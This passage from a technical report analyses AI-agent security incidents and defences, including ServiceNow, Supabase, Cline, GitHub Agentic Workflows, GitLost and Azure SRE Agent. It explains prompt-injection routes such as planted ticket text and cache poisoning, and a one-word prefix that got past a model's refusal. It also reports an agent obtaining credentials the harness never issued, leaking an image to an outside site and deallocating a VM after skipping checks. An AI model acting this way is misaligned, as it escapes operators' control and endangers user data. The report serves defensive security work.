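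The agents also ran with the privileges of whoever had started the session, unless an administrator configured them otherwise. This is sensible when that person is the only source of instructions, because an employee who can't open the payroll records can't get an agent to open them for her. But a help-desk agent reads text that other people wrote. Under the rule in the National Cyber Security Centre's post, its privileges should drop to those of the ticket's author, whereas Now Assist kept them at the level of the person who had asked it to read the ticket.

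### AppOmni's ticket demonstration

Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents could read and summarise incident tickets. Another, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and related records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As this user, Costello filed a ticket whose description contained an instruction for any agent that read it. He wrote that the agent could complete its task only if it first copied the description of another ticket into this one, and that if it couldn't do this itself, it could look for other agents that could. The user had no right to open the other ticket. Costello left ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout.

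When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it followed the instruction in the ticket and called on the Record Management agent. Working with the administrator's privileges, the agents copied the restricted description into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the attacker only leaves text for a more privileged person's agent to find, and never prompts the agent directly. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents out of the system.

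The result was the same as if one agent had held both sets of tools. This happened because discovery let the ticket reader use another agent to edit records, which its own tools apparently didn't allow, and because the administrator's session had access to the restricted ticket. Removing either discovery or the administrator's access would probably have stopped this attack, but text from the public can also reach a privileged agent directly.

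This was a researcher's demonstration, without a success rate or any known victims. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists it as risk research, not an incident. The index also found no published safety evaluations or third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so there is little to compare the demonstration with.

It is also unclear how much of the attack worked with default settings. Costello writes that such attacks succeed only when an agent's tools run without supervision. Discovery was on by default, but the tools may not have run without supervision by default. In his later research on another flaw, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records waited for confirmation before each step.

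Agents could also expose data this way by mistake. Suppose an employee writes that her ticket duplicates an older one and asks the help desk to combine them. An agent might read this as a request to copy the older ticket into hers and, lacking the tool to do so, call on an agent that has it. If the older ticket contained somebody's medical details, the employee would now have them. AppOmni tested only hostile text, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

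### Intended behaviour and its remedies

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings but, as far as the reports show, changed no code. Costello didn't dispute that the behaviour was intended. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming precisely because "it isn't a bug in the AI". They disagree about who should be responsible for a risky default. ServiceNow can fairly say that agents are useful partly because they cooperate, and that customers could change every setting involved. But Costello says most administrators don't know the Orchestrator and the ReAct Engine exist, which would make them unlikely to change those settings.

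His first remedy is to run privileged tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, where the user reviews each action before it happens. The administrator in the demonstration could then have noticed that an agent she had asked to read a ticket was about to overwrite it. Companies should also avoid turning on a setting that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is. ServiceNow's reference page lists it as off by default.

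The second is to put agents on separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. An agent that reads tickets then can't call on a record-editing agent outside its team. Costello concedes that an attacker could still misuse whatever the team can do, so separating the teams limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

Keeping agents on separate teams is also harder than it sounds. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* tells developers to build a team when a job needs different abilities, such as fetching data from one table and updating another. Such a job puts agents that read data and agents that change it on the same team. Separate teams protect jobs that only read data, but jobs that update it still need supervision or narrower permissions.

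AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents' actions and the messages they send each other. It sells a product for this, AgentGuard, and promotes it in the same post, so this advice deserves more scepticism than the advice on settings, which customers can follow without buying anything.

ServiceNow has since narrowed the permissions that agents inherit. With role masking, an agent can use one of the user's roles only if it is also on a list approved for that agent, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*. This is close to Thakker's rule for agents that work on an engineer's behalf. Administrators can narrow the roles further for each tool. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026, says masking is on by default. It adds that without masking, an agent inherits all the user's roles, which may increase the risk of privilege escalation.

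Role masking would probably have stopped the agents from granting the administrator role, because an agent that edits tickets doesn't need the roles that permit this. But it might not have protected the restricted ticket. An agent that edits tickets for the whole help desk needs a role that lets it open them, and that role would be on its approved list.

Administrators can instead give an agent a fixed identity with its own roles, which ServiceNow suggests for tasks that need elevated privileges. Role masking doesn't apply to these agents. Because such an agent has the same privileges no matter who calls it, a low-privileged user could trick it into misusing them (a confused deputy attack) without waiting for an administrator to open a ticket.

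Supervision is becoming less common on the platform. Early in 2026 ServiceNow announced a service-desk agent that would reset passwords and unlock accounts on its own. The company told TechTarget, in *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*, that such agents pass a case to a human when they are uncertain what to do, at thresholds each customer can set. That should help with some ordinary errors, but it is less reassuring about planted instructions, since an agent may follow one without registering any uncertainty.

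### CVE-2025-12420: a caller posing as an administrator

In January 2026 ServiceNow disclosed a second problem that Costello had found, listed as CVE-2025-12420. It involved the same Record Management agent, but this time an outsider could pose as an administrator and give the agent orders, without having to hide an instruction in a ticket and wait.

Companies can connect ServiceNow's chatbot to outside services such as Slack. The outside service identifies itself with a secret, and ServiceNow matches each person using the service to a ServiceNow account. For its new AI agent connections, ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer and required only an email address to match a person to an account. AppOmni explains that anyone with the secret could therefore act as any user whose email address they knew, without a password or a second proof of identity.

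Costello considered this flaw a fairly small risk by itself. An impostor could send messages to support staff in an administrator's name but would never see the replies. The flaw became critical because the same entry point could start AI agents, even ones the company had not deployed to any channel. ServiceNow's AI agents application came with the Record Management agent, which had a tool that could create records in any table. Costello got the agent to create a new account and then make that account an administrator.

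This tool ran in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before each of the two steps. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he could guess when they were due and answer yes, because the system took his reply for the administrator's. Supervised mode protects a real administrator from a misled agent, but it couldn't stop an attacker who was giving the approvals himself. Separate teams would not have helped either, since Costello could name the powerful agent directly without needing another agent to find it.

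The cause was weak authentication in ordinary software, much like the missing ownership check at Meta, but the potential damage depended on what the agents behind it could do. ServiceNow's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws run by MITRE (2026) classifies the problem as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", although it describes impersonation. Both fit, because without an agent able to create administrators, the impostor could only have sent one-way messages to the help desk.

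AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts. It replaced the shared credentials, removed the Record Management agent and provided updates for customers who run the software themselves. The catalogue entry, published on 12 January, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that records no exploitation. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reports none, but says systems without the update remain at risk.

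Costello calls these point-in-time fixes because customers can build equally powerful agents themselves. He recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside person is matched to an account, reviewing every agent before it goes live, and switching off agents that nobody uses.

### SEAgent: rules about where an instruction came from

Team settings determine which agents can talk to each other, and role lists determine what each may do, but neither takes account of where an instruction came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a system that does consider an instruction's origin. It applies mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that individual agents can't waive.

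They define privilege escalation as any action an agent takes outside *T(q)*, the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*. Actions include both tool calls and messages between agents. If an administrator asks for a summary of a ticket, *T(q)* includes reading that ticket but not asking another agent to copy a different one. *T(q)* isn't known in advance, so SEAgent has to approximate it.

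To do this, it draws a graph of each request as it runs, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and the flow of information as arrows. In AppOmni's demonstration, the graph would run from the tool that read the ticket to the first agent, then to the Record Management agent and on to the tool that edits records. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that is, whether its output is trusted, and whether its output is personal. Each agent has a label for whether it comes from a verified source.

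Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. The first policy that matches determines whether SEAgent blocks the call, asks the user or allows it. If none matches, SEAgent allows the call. One policy blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity, however many agents lie in between. Another stops an unverified agent from causing such actions through a trusted one.

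Ji and colleagues tested this on two public collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and office work, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defence and never against SEAgent. They added attacks through poisoned databases to the other collection, InjecAgent. These succeeded in about 50% to 80% of cases without a defence, depending on the type of harm, and never against SEAgent.

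IsolateGPT, an earlier design, also separates components, keeping each tool in its own compartment under a central planning model. This cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo to 0.82%. But the compartments gave little protection when poisoned text reached the planner, and between 43% and 55% of those attacks succeeded.

Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another, so they relied on a case study. A user installs a web search agent from an untrusted source, and its hidden instructions make it ask the household's smart lock agent to open the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent complies. With SEAgent running, the search agent has the unverified label and the unlocking tool has the high-sensitivity label, so a policy matches and the door stays shut. This shows that the mechanism works on a case its designers chose, but not how often it would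 fail.

A larger test used teams of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks, but without labels or policy enforcement, so it measured task success and overhead, not protection against attacks. Checking the policies took a few thousandths of a second. The agents completed slightly more travel tasks than an unprotected team and clearly more mortgage tasks. They also used over 30% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), because SEAgent's memory module passes on only the relevant history.

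The same module was more expensive in short conversations with a single agent:

| Tools needed for the task | Correct without SEAgent | Correct with SEAgent and its memory | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% | 1.83 s | 5.79 s |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% | 1.83 s | 5.62 s |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% | 1.97 s | 3.12 s |

Ji and colleagues see no noticeable loss of usability here, citing an overall fall in correctness from 72.97% to 68.29%. But correctness fell further on two-tool tasks, enough to matter at a help desk where most jobs involve looking something up and then changing it.

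With the memory module off, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia. They measured false alarms and attacks on different sets of tasks, so the 0% result doesn't show how much legitimate work the same rules would have blocked in AgentDojo.

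SEAgent's labels would be just as awkward to assign at ServiceNow. Tickets sit in the company's own database, so an administrator might reasonably label the tool that reads them as local, but the main policy covers only external content. The first agent in AppOmni's demonstration came from ServiceNow, so it would probably count as verified. With those labels, no policy would match and SEAgent would allow the copying. Labelling tickets as external and unfiltered would stop the attack, but it would also block any legitimate job in which an agent reads a ticket and then makes a moderately sensitive change.

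Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. PocketOS's agent exceeded its privileges without hostile input. None of the published policies covers a path from a local file to a deletion.

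## Support tickets and code issues: public text that reaches a privileged agent

ServiceNow's agents passed a stranger's instruction along by calling each other. Agents that never call each other can also pass one along if they share storage. A support agent might save a customer's message in a database that a developer's agent later searches, or two automated jobs might load files from the same cache. Researchers have found such routes involving the database company Supabase, the coding tool Cline and the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone probably used the Cline route in a real attack, while the other two are known only from demonstrations.

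| | Who wrote the text | Where it sat | What read it | With what rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | A customer | A table of support messages | A developer's coding agent | Full access to the database |
| Cline, first step | Anyone with a GitHub account | The title of a public issue | An issue-sorting agent | Read code, edit issues, run commands on a temporary machine |
| Cline, second step | Whoever controlled that agent | A build cache | The nightly release job, an ordinary program | Publish new versions of Cline |
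| GitHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | A public issue | An agent that answers issues | Read private code, request a public comment |

### Supabase: a customer's message in the developer's database

Supabase provides databases for app developers, who can connect a coding agent to their database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to a model in a standard format. In 2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated what could go wrong with this setup when the app is a help desk.

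Tansive, a vendor of agent security software, describes the layout as two tables for support tickets and their messages, and a third for secret keys to other services. A customer posted a message with instructions for the coding agent to copy the keys into the same support thread. When a developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, its agent read the message and copied the keys into the thread, where the customer could read them.

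Supabase's row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each user may see, would have stopped the customer from opening the table of keys directly. But the agent used a database identity that is not subject to those rules, according to the General Analysis post quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025). Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the server merely had higher privileges in this case. Either way, the rules did not block the requests the agent made for the customer.

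Adding a separate AI support agent would not have changed this. Even if that agent could only talk to customers and file their messages, it would have filed this one too, and the developer's agent would have found it in the same table.

Supabase accepts that the attack works, though it said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool. The warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice is now never to connect an agent to production data. An anonymised copy of the database might still contain the hostile message, but it would hold no real keys to steal. Supabase admits that many of its users build their apps directly on the live database, so this advice may not help the people who most need it.

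Supabase also recommends read-only mode as the default. In this mode, the agent's queries run under a database user that can't write. This would have stopped the agent from copying the keys into the thread. It would also prevent accidents, such as an agent reading "please remove my old account" in a ticket and deleting the records itself. But the agent could still read the keys, and could leak them if it had another way to send data out, such as a tool for fetching web pages.

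In the discussion thread *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), one commenter proposed using one model context to read tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules. Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. Like the hosting company's form, the commenter's design would work only if the code kept free text from passing through.

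### Cline: what the triage job shared with the release job

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors. In December 2025, its maintainers added another agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests people post on the project's GitHub page. The agent was a Claude model running in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. Its instructions included each issue's title, and it could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

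Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that the job's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues but not change the code. A separate nightly job held the tokens for publishing new versions.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how the triage agent and the nightly job were connected. Jobs on GitHub save time by keeping downloaded libraries in a cache. Every job that runs on a project's main branch can use the same cache, even if nobody configured it to. A stranger who took control of the triage agent could replace the cached libraries with altered ones. The nightly job would then load and run them, giving the stranger access to the publishing tokens.

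GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but Khan found a way around this. A change to GitHub's rules for clearing old entries had made the workaround easier a month before Cline added the agent. An error by the triage agent was much less likely than an attack to reach the release job, because replacing an entry took deliberate work.

The nightly and production releases also shared credentials, so a token stolen from the nightly job could publish the version that ordinary users install, even though the production release job loaded nothing from the cache. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single product, and Cline used one publisher for both the nightly and production versions. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, both versions of Cline's command-line tool used the same package. Cline told Khan that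 production releases required a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied only to Cline's own release process, so a thief with the token could publish without approval.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where the agent followed his planted instruction every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply despite several attempts, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. Npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the replacement appeared complete. The next day Khan passed on a message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

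On 17 February an unknown person used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. That version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no other change to the package.

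Nobody has shown publicly how the thief got the token. Khan found failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces left by his own published test tool, so someone had probably tampered with the cache. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but can't confirm it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also calls the method of theft unconfirmed, and the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" got in through the triage agent.

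The limits on the triage job did protect the source code, where Cline's audit found no unauthorised changes. Cline's plug-in for JetBrains editors was also safe because it had its own repository and publishing credentials. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, so that a stolen nightly token couldn't affect production.

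Microsoft (2026) advises treating an AI job that reads untrusted GitHub text as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, tools for reading files or a way to communicate externally. Cline's triage job fits that description. But Microsoft's list of risk factors doesn't include shared caches, so a team could remove every listed factor from the triage job without noticing that the release job loads files from the same cache.

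### GitHub Agentic Workflows: one job reads, another writes

GitHub now offers a ready-made, open-source version of this separation called Agentic Workflows. Developers describe a task in plain English, such as sorting issues or updating documentation, and a coding agent does it inside GitHub Actions. GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

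GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. It never sees the keys for the model or its tools, because separate containers hold them and attach them to its requests. By default, it can read the repository but can't change it.

When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it places a request in a buffer. After the agent stops, ordinary programs check the buffer. They reject any kind of action the workflow's author hasn't allowed and enforce limits, such as a maximum of three proposed code changes per run. They also remove secrets and unwanted links from the text. Then a separate job with write permission carries out the remaining requests. GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository.

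This is close to the design of OpenSSH, because the more privileged part is a program that accepts a fixed set of requests. It also reduces the harm from honest mistakes, since an agent that wrongly decides to comment on every open issue will soon reach its limit.

The checks don't necessarily include a person, though. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the system can publish text or even merge code automatically, depending on how the author configures it. In July 2026 GitHub added a feature that holds an agent's changes to issues for approval when the agent is less confident about them, but GitHub (2026) calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to edit issues can make the change without suggesting it first. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections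 also don't cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permissions.

### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma described a leak that didn't require the agent to have write permission. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a public issue could make an agent disclose material from an organisation's private repositories. Noma tested this on its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

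When someone assigned an issue, the agent read it and replied with a public comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and included a question about the contents of a private repository's introductory file. The agent fetched the file and posted it publicly. The model had refused the same instruction until the researchers put one extra word in front of it.

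The agent stayed within its limits on writing. It changed no code, and the workflow's author had allowed it to post comments. But nothing stopped it from putting private text into a public comment. The step that removes secrets might not help, since an introductory file may contain no passwords or keys.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. His *GitHub MCP Exploited* applies the term to an earlier demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, in which a public issue led an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server to reveal a user's private information. Moving writes to a separate job doesn't remove any of the three conditions when public comments are allowed, because the job that posts the comments sends the data out for the agent.

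Noma presents this as a vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions. GitHub's documentation partly supports the second view. An agent can read other private repositories only if the workflow's author adds an access token for them, and GitHub's *Example* describes a setting that restricts which repositories the agent can read. An agent given only the access its task required would have had little to leak. But a triage agent gives better answers if it can consult internal notes, so authors have a reason to grant it more access.

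SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* repeats Noma's claim that an attacker only needs to open an issue and wait. That is slightly too strong for the workflow Noma tested, which started only when the issue was assigned, but it would hold in an organisation that assigns every new issue automatically.

It isn't clear how GitHub responded. Noma had proposed that GitHub warn users in its documentation about sharing access between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* said in July that GitHub had neither added the warning nor answered questions from The Register. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by the vendor Kiteworks, says GitHub later updated its documentation but that Noma considers the design flaw unresolved. No other report confirms the update.

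### Labels that stay with the data

The GitLost leak looks preventable, although The Next Web also reported that GitLost can't be fixed in code. That may be true of prompt injection in general, but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains a method called decentralized information flow control, which would prevent this leak even if the model were still as easy to fool.

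The method gives every agent and every resource, such as a file or an issue, two sets of labels. The secrecy labels record where data came from, and the integrity labels record how far to trust it. If *S* stands for secrecy and *I* for integrity, a small program applies these rules each time the agent uses a tool:

- The agent may read a resource if *S*(resource) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(resource) ⊇ *I*(agent).
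- The agent may write to a resource if *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(resource) and *I*(resource) ⊆ *I*(agent).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse. In Noma's test, an agent allowed to read the private repository would carry that repository's secrecy label. A public issue has no secrecy labels, so the agent's set is not contained in the issue's set and the program blocks the comment. It would also block an honest mistake, such as an agent answering a customer's public question from a confidential product plan. However, it would also block a harmless answer unless someone with the right to release the information approved it.

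GitHub Next says that the product tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so its filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". For now it enforces only integrity, hiding any text that ranks below a level the workflow's author chooses. Code that a maintainer has accepted ranks highest, followed by posts from owners and collaborators, other contributors, and finally strangers with no history on the project. A strict setting would have hidden a stranger's issue from Noma's agent, but it would also hide every bug report from a new user, which is a serious loss for an agent meant to sort bug reports.

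The integrity levels have their own weakness when agents share storage. GitHub Next treats everything in a private repository as approved, along with posts by certain bots, including GitHub's Copilot. If Copilot quoted a stranger's instruction in a comment, or a bot copied a public issue into a private repository, the quoted or copied text would apparently count as approved. A label based only on the latest author or location doesn't record where the text originally came from. To be useful, the label has to stay with the text when it is copied or summarised, so that the boundary applies to shared data as well as to the conversation.

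The hosting company's design has a gap of this kind. Its form keeps the shop owner's chat away from the operations agent, but the database the agent restores contains delivery notes written by her customers. If the agent reads some orders to check that the restore worked, a stranger's text reaches an agent that can overwrite databases. The ticket poses the same problem if the agent has to read it before adding the result.

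An ordinary program could check the database and report only whether it passed, and the agent could add that result to the ticket without opening the database. When the agent needs to read the orders, perhaps to find out why a restore failed, it should do so in a separate run that can't change anything. Any repair it proposes should go back through the approval gates.

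## Azure SRE Agent: limits placed outside an infrastructure agent

An infrastructure agent can't always avoid text from strangers. To find out why a website keeps failing, it has to read the site's logs, and anyone who visits the site can add a line to them. Microsoft sells an agent for this work, Azure SRE Agent, to its Azure cloud customers. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent investigates alerts, answers engineers' questions in a chat and can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including ones that restart or resize servers. According to Microsoft, only the permissions of the agent's own account limit what it can do. An employee posting as dchelupati (2026) announced the agent's general release on 10 March in *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*, and wrote that the team also uses it on its own service.

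In a 2026 account of the agent's security, Microsoft assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because a planted log line misleads it or because it makes a mistake. Instructions in a prompt can't rule this out, and neither can a safety check that the agent can edit. Microsoft therefore moved the limits into the surrounding system, where the agent can't change them.

### Four failures without an attacker

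Microsoft describes four failures that led to the redesign. In an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub credential expired. The harness, the program that runs the model and fetches credentials for it, was on the same machine. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. The researcher did, and the agent saved the new credentials, which the harness had not issued, for later use.

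Another time, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition website. The screenshot was a test image, but a real one could have put customer data on an unknown company's server.

In the third failure, the agent was investigating a problem when it found a credential that someone had left in a customer's code. It repeated the credential in its report and saved a copy in its memory, with a reminder not to use it. The secret now existed in two more places, and nobody replacing it would have known to look there.

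The fourth affected a running machine. The agent's instructions required five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine (shut it down and released its hardware). After the third check, the logging service stopped responding. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated this one too. Microsoft doesn't say what was running on the machine or whether anyone lost service.

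In three of these cases the agent was getting around an obstacle, much as PocketOS's agent did.

### A separate machine for the agent's code

In the original design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and any code the model wrote shared one machine. Microsoft took this layout from coding assistants, where a person is usually watching.

In the first layer of the new design, the model and the harness run in one place, while the tools and the code the model writes run in a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer with its own operating system. The two sides communicate through a narrow set of structured requests. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, the lighter form of isolation that GitHub uses for its workflows, because containers share the core of the host's operating system.

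The agent can still inspect files and start programs inside its virtual machine, but it can no longer read the harness and copy the login procedure. Outgoing connections pass through a proxy, a separate program that blocks any destination the policy doesn't allow. If the agent tried to upload another screenshot, the proxy would block the request. According to Microsoft's security documentation, each tool call runs in a new process that ends with the call, so settings from one call aren't available to another.

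Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the network, though. The security documentation describes a proxy that limits the agent's code to known services. But in its network integration guidance, Microsoft writes that the agent can reach any internet address by default, and recommends that companies route its traffic through their own virtual network. The two descriptions may cover different traffic or different versions. A customer relying on the network limits to prevent leaks should test them first.

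The split resembles OpenSSH's, except that the model is on the trusted side. The model still reads the logs, so an attacker who plants a line in them can make it request the wrong action, and the virtual machine will carry out that action unless another layer stops it.

### Credentials that work once

The tools still have to log in to GitHub, Azure and other services. Any program in the virtual machine could steal a credential stored there. Blocking unfamiliar destinations wouldn't prevent the theft, because the program could send the credential out through GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach.

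Microsoft's second layer gives the tools a handle, a placeholder with no value outside the system. When a tool sends a request containing a handle, the proxy checks it, swaps it for a real short-lived credential and forwards the request. Each handle works only for:

- the tool call that asked for it
- one destination, such as a single code repository
- one operation, such as adding changes to a single branch
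- one use, so repeating the request achieves nothing.

Thakker objected that such proxies attach credentials to whatever the agent sends. These restrictions address much of that objection, since the proxy refuses a request that doesn't match its handle. But Microsoft doesn't explain how the system determines which destination and operation to authorise. If it takes them from the agent's request, a confused agent will receive a valid handle for the wrong server.

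If the agent had found a handle instead of PocketOS's domain token, the handle would have been useless to it. The hosting company could use the same method for restores. If the proxy took the details from the approved form, the operations agent would receive a handle for restoring one backup to one database, and could not use it to delete a different volume if the restore failed.

The security documentation is less strict than Microsoft's account here too. It lists single-use tokens for tool calls, but also tokens for the agent's Azure identity that last about an hour. It describes a service that issues a short-lived token "to the tool process", which runs inside the virtual machine, whereas in the account no real credential ever enters that machine. This token may be the same thing as the handle, but Microsoft doesn't make this clear.

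Handles don't help with secrets that arrive as ordinary data, like the credential in the customer's code. Microsoft is running an internal pilot of a filter that removes such secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The filter can only remove what it recognises as a secret.

### Approval by operation, target and evidence

Neither of these layers would have stopped the agent from deallocating the machine, because it did so without stealing a credential or leaking data. It had the authority to deallocate machines and used it at the wrong time, through a route that the approval policy didn't cover.

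The third layer determines which changes can go ahead without human approval. Under Microsoft's current production rule, the agent can read on its own, must wait for approval before making any change, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft considers this rule safe but points out that it treats every change alike, even though the same command can restart a spare test server or a critical one.

Microsoft wants to replace the blanket rule with an independent guard that scores each proposed action before it runs. The score would depend on the operation, the target and the evidence, including whether the evidence is current and supported by a second source. Low-risk actions with good evidence would proceed, and the rest would wait for a person. In the deallocation case, the guard should have stopped the agent because two of the five checks were missing.

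Microsoft is still building this layer and calls it the least settled part of the design. Alerts and scheduled tasks can already start an investigation when nobody is in the chat. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the guard is a program with fixed rules or a model, like the classifiers some coding tools use instead of prompting a person. The difference matters because a model might treat a planted log line as evidence.

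The current production rule doesn't necessarily apply to customers. Microsoft's documentation describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent waits for approval before changing anything in Azure, and in Autonomous mode it acts at once. Review is the general default, but scheduled tasks and response plans (instructions for handling a type of incident) default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls. The production rule is stricter, and may describe how Microsoft runs the agent itself. Microsoft recommends that customers use Review for production incidents and watch what the agent proposes for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on any kind of case.

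### An environment fitted to the caller

Members of a team usually share one agent but have different rights. If the agent has one identity and one memory for everyone, it can become a confused deputy, using its own rights to do something for a junior engineer that she isn't allowed to do herself. She could also influence what it stores in memory, and so change how it later acts for an administrator.

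In the fourth layer, the caller's role therefore determines which tools the agent has, which systems it can reach, which memory it can read or change, which credentials the proxy may supply and which actions need approval. These limits are set before the agent starts to reason. Microsoft allows them to narrow the caller's authority but never allows the agent to widen it.

The rule can be written as an intersection. Let *C* be the actions the caller may cause, *A* the actions the agent's own identity may perform, and *T* the actions the task allows. The permitted actions *P* are then:

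*P* = *C* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in every set. *P* can never be larger than *C*, so a caller gains no permissions by going through a powerful agent. Thakker's rule for infrastructure agents combined *C* and *A*. Adding *T* also excludes actions that the engineer and the agent are both allowed to take but this job doesn't need.

### One restart, three callers

Suppose a company's production website is slow because it has run out of memory, and three people each ask the agent to restart it. The agent's identity has permission to restart the site, so the restart is in *A*. The task is to restart this one site, so the restart is also in *T*. The agent is in Review mode.

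The roles come from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. The operator here is an on-call engineer with the Standard User role, who can request actions but not approve them.

| Caller | What the role allows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations, logs and incidents | The server rejects the message, so the agent never receives the request |
| Operator | Chat, run diagnostics, request actions | The agent investigates and proposes a restart, then waits for an administrator |
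| Administrator | All of these, and approve actions | The agent proposes a restart, the administrator approves it and the agent restarts the site |

The operator's request succeeds only when an administrator approves it, because the approval replaces the operator's authority in *C* with the administrator's. An administrator can apparently approve her own request, so the product doesn't enforce separation of duties for administrators' requests.

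If the agent decided to delete the site and rebuild it, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, the system should block the deletion for all three callers. The administrator may have the right to delete the site, but deletion isn't in *T*.

### Where the product departs from the rule

If the agent's identity can only read, the restart is outside *A*, and under a strict intersection nobody could get one. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a fallback in which the agent asks an administrator to lend it her permissions for that operation only. This is a reasonable way to handle an unusual job, since a person with the authority has agreed to it. But an administrator who misreads the prompt could authorise damage that the agent's own permissions would have prevented.

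Two other features could apparently let an operator get the restart without anyone else's approval. According to Microsoft's documentation on tool access policies, any user can add a rule that permits a tool within one conversation. The tool then runs immediately, even in Review mode and even if an administrator's rule requires the agent to ask first. Only an administrator's outright ban overrides the user's rule. Standard Users can also create scheduled tasks, which are Autonomous by default. As described, these features widen the caller's authority, but Microsoft documents them separately, so the product may have a further check that prevents this.

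Read access raises a similar problem. In a Microsoft example from the product's preview period, the agent runs diagnostics for an engineer under its own privileged identity, limited by that identity's rights. An engineer might therefore learn things from the agent's answer that she couldn't look up herself.

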